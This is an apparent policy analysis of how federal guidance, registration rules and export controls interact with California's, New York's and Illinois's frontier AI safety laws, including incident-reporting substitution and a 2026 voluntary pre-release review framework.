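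By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers in the state's frontier AI act. It must consider thresholds in federal guidance but doesn't have to adopt them. It must align its recommendation with a definition in a federal law or regulation, but only where this suits the act's purposes. The legislature then decides whether to change the definitions.

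The Illinois audit depends heavily on people outside government. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase accountants developed for financial statements, and must have worked with experts on the safety of frontier models. They judge whether the developer has complied with the framework duties, which suggests the looser reading in the table. But a framework has to describe how the developer assesses whether its safeguards work, and an auditor can hardly check that without looking at the tests. The first few audits will probably settle which reading applies, and outsiders will see only redacted versions.

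### When federal guidance replaces a state duty

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations that accept federal laws, rules or guidance documents in place of the state's incident-reporting requirements. A federal document qualifies if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can choose to follow the federal standards by notifying the office. Meeting them then counts as complying with California's reporting duty, and failing to meet them violates California law.

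A nonbinding federal guidance document can become binding in California for companies that choose to follow it. The law firm Thompson Coburn describes the Illinois version as applying if the federal government "enacts" equivalent requirements, but the text is broader because it also covers guidance documents, which are not enacted.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the state accepts the document | By regulation | By regulation | By listing it on a website |
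| Is acceptance optional? | Yes | Yes | No, if a document qualifies |
| What it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Must it require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state still receive the incident reports? | Not necessarily | Yes, as copies | Not necessarily |
| If the document stops qualifying | The office must revoke the regulation | The office must revoke the regulation | The agency must update its website |

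New York's version is the most careful. California's office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but it might have few to summarise if the largest developers reported only to the federal government.

Illinois compensates for its broad version of the clause with stricter conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a federal document must match the state's requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits. No published federal document appears to require such audits of frontier developers, so none seems to qualify yet. If one ever does, a developer that follows it could count as complying with the whole act, including its whistleblower protections, even though a federal document doesn't have to protect whistleblowers to qualify. A court could probably avoid that result, because a developer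 counts as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standards.

Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance that asks developers to report incidents within ten days. California designates the guidance as a way to meet SB 53's reporting requirement, and a developer declares that it will follow it. A year later the agency changes ten days to thirty. If California's regulation names the dated version, the developer must still report within ten days. This is the more likely outcome, because California normally requires regulations to identify outside documents by title and date. If the regulation also covers later versions, the developer immediately gets thirty days, although SB 53 allows only fifteen. California then has to revoke its regulation, and the developer keeps the longer deadline until it does.

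If the agency shortens the deadline to two days, and the regulation covers later versions, a developer that reports on the third day has broken California law. But the developer can withdraw its declaration at any time and return to the fifteen-day deadline for future incidents. So developers can keep a loosened standard until the state acts but leave a tightened one immediately, much as signatories of the EU's code can leave if a revision is too strict.

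The form of the state's decision also affects who can challenge it. California lets any interested person ask a court whether a regulation is valid, so a campaign group could argue that a designated document is too weak. It is less clear whether the group could challenge a listing on an Illinois website.

### Federal influence without a designation

A federal agency can also affect state duties when no state has designated anything. All three laws require a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards. The obvious source of these is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, whose guidance is voluntary. If a developer promises in its framework to follow the current version of a NIST document, the state can enforce that promise, and any edit NIST makes to the document changes the developer's duty. To avoid this, careful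 lawyers will have developers commit only to a dated version.

Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. If a federal agency advises them that certain test results are sensitive, they have a reason to publish less. They must still describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years.

The California Legislature also made a concession that New York's act does not contain. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal agency tests a model under a contract that forbids the developer to disclose the results, the developer can argue that it may leave them out of its California report. Nobody has to check whether the federal arrangement is equivalent, and the public may never see the contract. The clause is probably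 meant to keep California out of defence work, but its wording is broader.

### What New York's financial regulator might do

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks and insurers, often through letters and FAQs. Its cybersecurity rule requires companies to use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code. In an October 2024 industry letter on AI threats, DFS suggested avoiding text-message codes and voice or video checks, because attackers using AI can defeat them. It added that the letter imposed no new requirements. DFS has also used an FAQ to relax the duty to report unsuccessful attacks, telling companies to use their judgement and report only the more serious ones.

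New York's new AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), could easily use guidance to change developers' duties under the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November. The Act requires these developers to describe "in detail" how they protect unreleased model weights, and DIGIT could publish a letter listing the protections it expects them to describe. It could also publish an FAQ explaining when the 72-hour period for reporting an incident begins. The period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which could mean when an engineer notices a strange log or when the safety team has finished investigating.

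DIGIT will have less influence over AI developers than DFS has over banks, because it doesn't license or examine them. DIGIT can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day without a valid registration, but only the attorney general can seek the million-dollar penalties. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Developers will want to know whether that unit shares DIGIT's interpretations, since DIGIT can't promise that the attorney general won't sue.

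Registration gives DIGIT some influence of its own. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, and the office decides the statement's form and what information it must contain. Adding a question to the form is quicker than making a rule. But courts might not accept an ambitious question, because the act lists only modest details such as owners, addresses and contacts.

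The least visible way to loosen the act is for DIGIT to agree to a developer's request to send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months. The summaries are exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders would have trouble finding out how often a company reports. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" without the state's agreement, as long as it notifies the state.

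Governor Hochul suggested going further in September, when she said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The RAISE Act lets the office make rules to implement its provisions and consider extra reporting and publication requirements. A mandatory kill switch fits neither description, so it would probably need a new law. DIGIT could still ask developers to explain in their frameworks how they would shut down a model during an incident, and a company might build a switch rather than admit that it has none.

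New York's interpretations could also spread to other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets the office pass incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion. The three states define an incident in the same words, so a developer that had reported an event in New York would find it awkward to tell California that the event wasn't an incident.

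### The voluntary framework

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It calls for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Just Security, an online legal journal, notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and argues that the president couldn't have created a licensing system without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

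The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The framework is therefore harder to check than guidance, which is by definition published. Federal law gives people some protection against policies that an agency should have published but didn't, unless they knew about them, as participating developers presumably do. A senator would also struggle to use the Congressional Review Act against a text that Congress hasn't seen.

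The public doesn't even know which models the framework covers. A Tech Policy Press article examines possible triggers, from a published compute threshold to a classified assessment of capabilities. Developers can measure compute and know it in advance, but they can also stay just under a threshold or improve a model after training with very little extra compute. The article recommends using compute only as a first filter, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for changes made after training.

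A secret trigger is harder to evade, which is a fair argument for keeping some of the tests classified. But it hardly justifies hiding how long a review takes, who decides, or whether a company can appeal, since foreign hackers would learn little from those details.

### How voluntary is it?

On 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department allowed them back on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Public access ended altogether, probably because a company that can't check every user's nationality has to shut out everyone.

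The legal instrument was probably an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022. The letter is binding, so it is not guidance, but Commerce can send one without notice and comment. The legal basis is less clear if the ban covered people abroad who only used a model running on American servers. Commerce said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not in itself an export. Commerce would have had to explain why that opinion did not apply, perhaps by treating the model's answers as controlled technology.

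Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a think tank usually sympathetic to the technology industry, describes it as a compulsory system of approval before release. In October a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reached much the same conclusion.

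The government says that it has created no licence and that developers take part by choice. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* notes that the White House still opposes AI regulation in principle while intervening company by company. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that supporters of closer oversight think the government has to keep up with fast-improving models and stop national security threats before they emerge. Their worry had some basis, since Anthropic's models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

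The critics are right about how the system works in practice. Parrillo found that firms follow guidance most closely when they need an agency's approval and a delay would be expensive. No statute requires approval here, but developers have seen the government take two models off the market, and a delay of a few weeks can cost the maker of a leading model a lot of money. The prediction in Just Security that courts would block a licensing system depends on a company being willing to sue. A developer that has quietly shared its model and received no objection has little reason to sue, and suing would risk making it the target of the next export control.

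The system could still be stricter or looser than a statute, because officials can ask for more than Congress would have approved or approve a favoured company with little scrutiny. Outsiders cannot compare how officials treat different developers.

### A published rule that nobody enforces

Commerce already had a general rule on exporting advanced models, the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in a May 2025 press release that it would no longer enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. The rule's threshold for model weights was 10²⁶ operations, the number that the three states later used. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes possible forms of the promised replacement, from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls on particular smuggling hotspots.

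In the 13 months after that press release, Commerce went from suspending a licensing rule for a whole industry to imposing controls on one company's models. The Diffusion Rule mostly covered chips and stored weights, whereas the June measure apparently restricted who could use a finished product. But a developer reading the Code of Federal Regulations in early June 2026 would have found a duty that the government didn't enforce and no warning of the control it was about to impose.

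### The FTC and state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order targeting state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, according to Alston & Bird. The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, on the theory that such laws force companies to deceive their users. The order's main example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

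An FTC policy statement issued under that instruction can't override a state law. Only federal law can, and after *Loper Bright* a court would interpret the FTC Act for itself. The theory also fits the three frontier laws badly, because they require developers to publish and report information and don't dictate what models may answer. They also forbid developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the FTC Act's ban on deception might well cover too.

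The statement could still have some effect. The Justice Department could cite it when challenging state AI laws in court, as the same order requires, and legislators in other states might hesitate to pass laws that a federal agency calls deceptive. Against SB 53 itself, a confidentiality clause in a testing contract would be more effective for the administration, because California has already agreed to honour such clauses.
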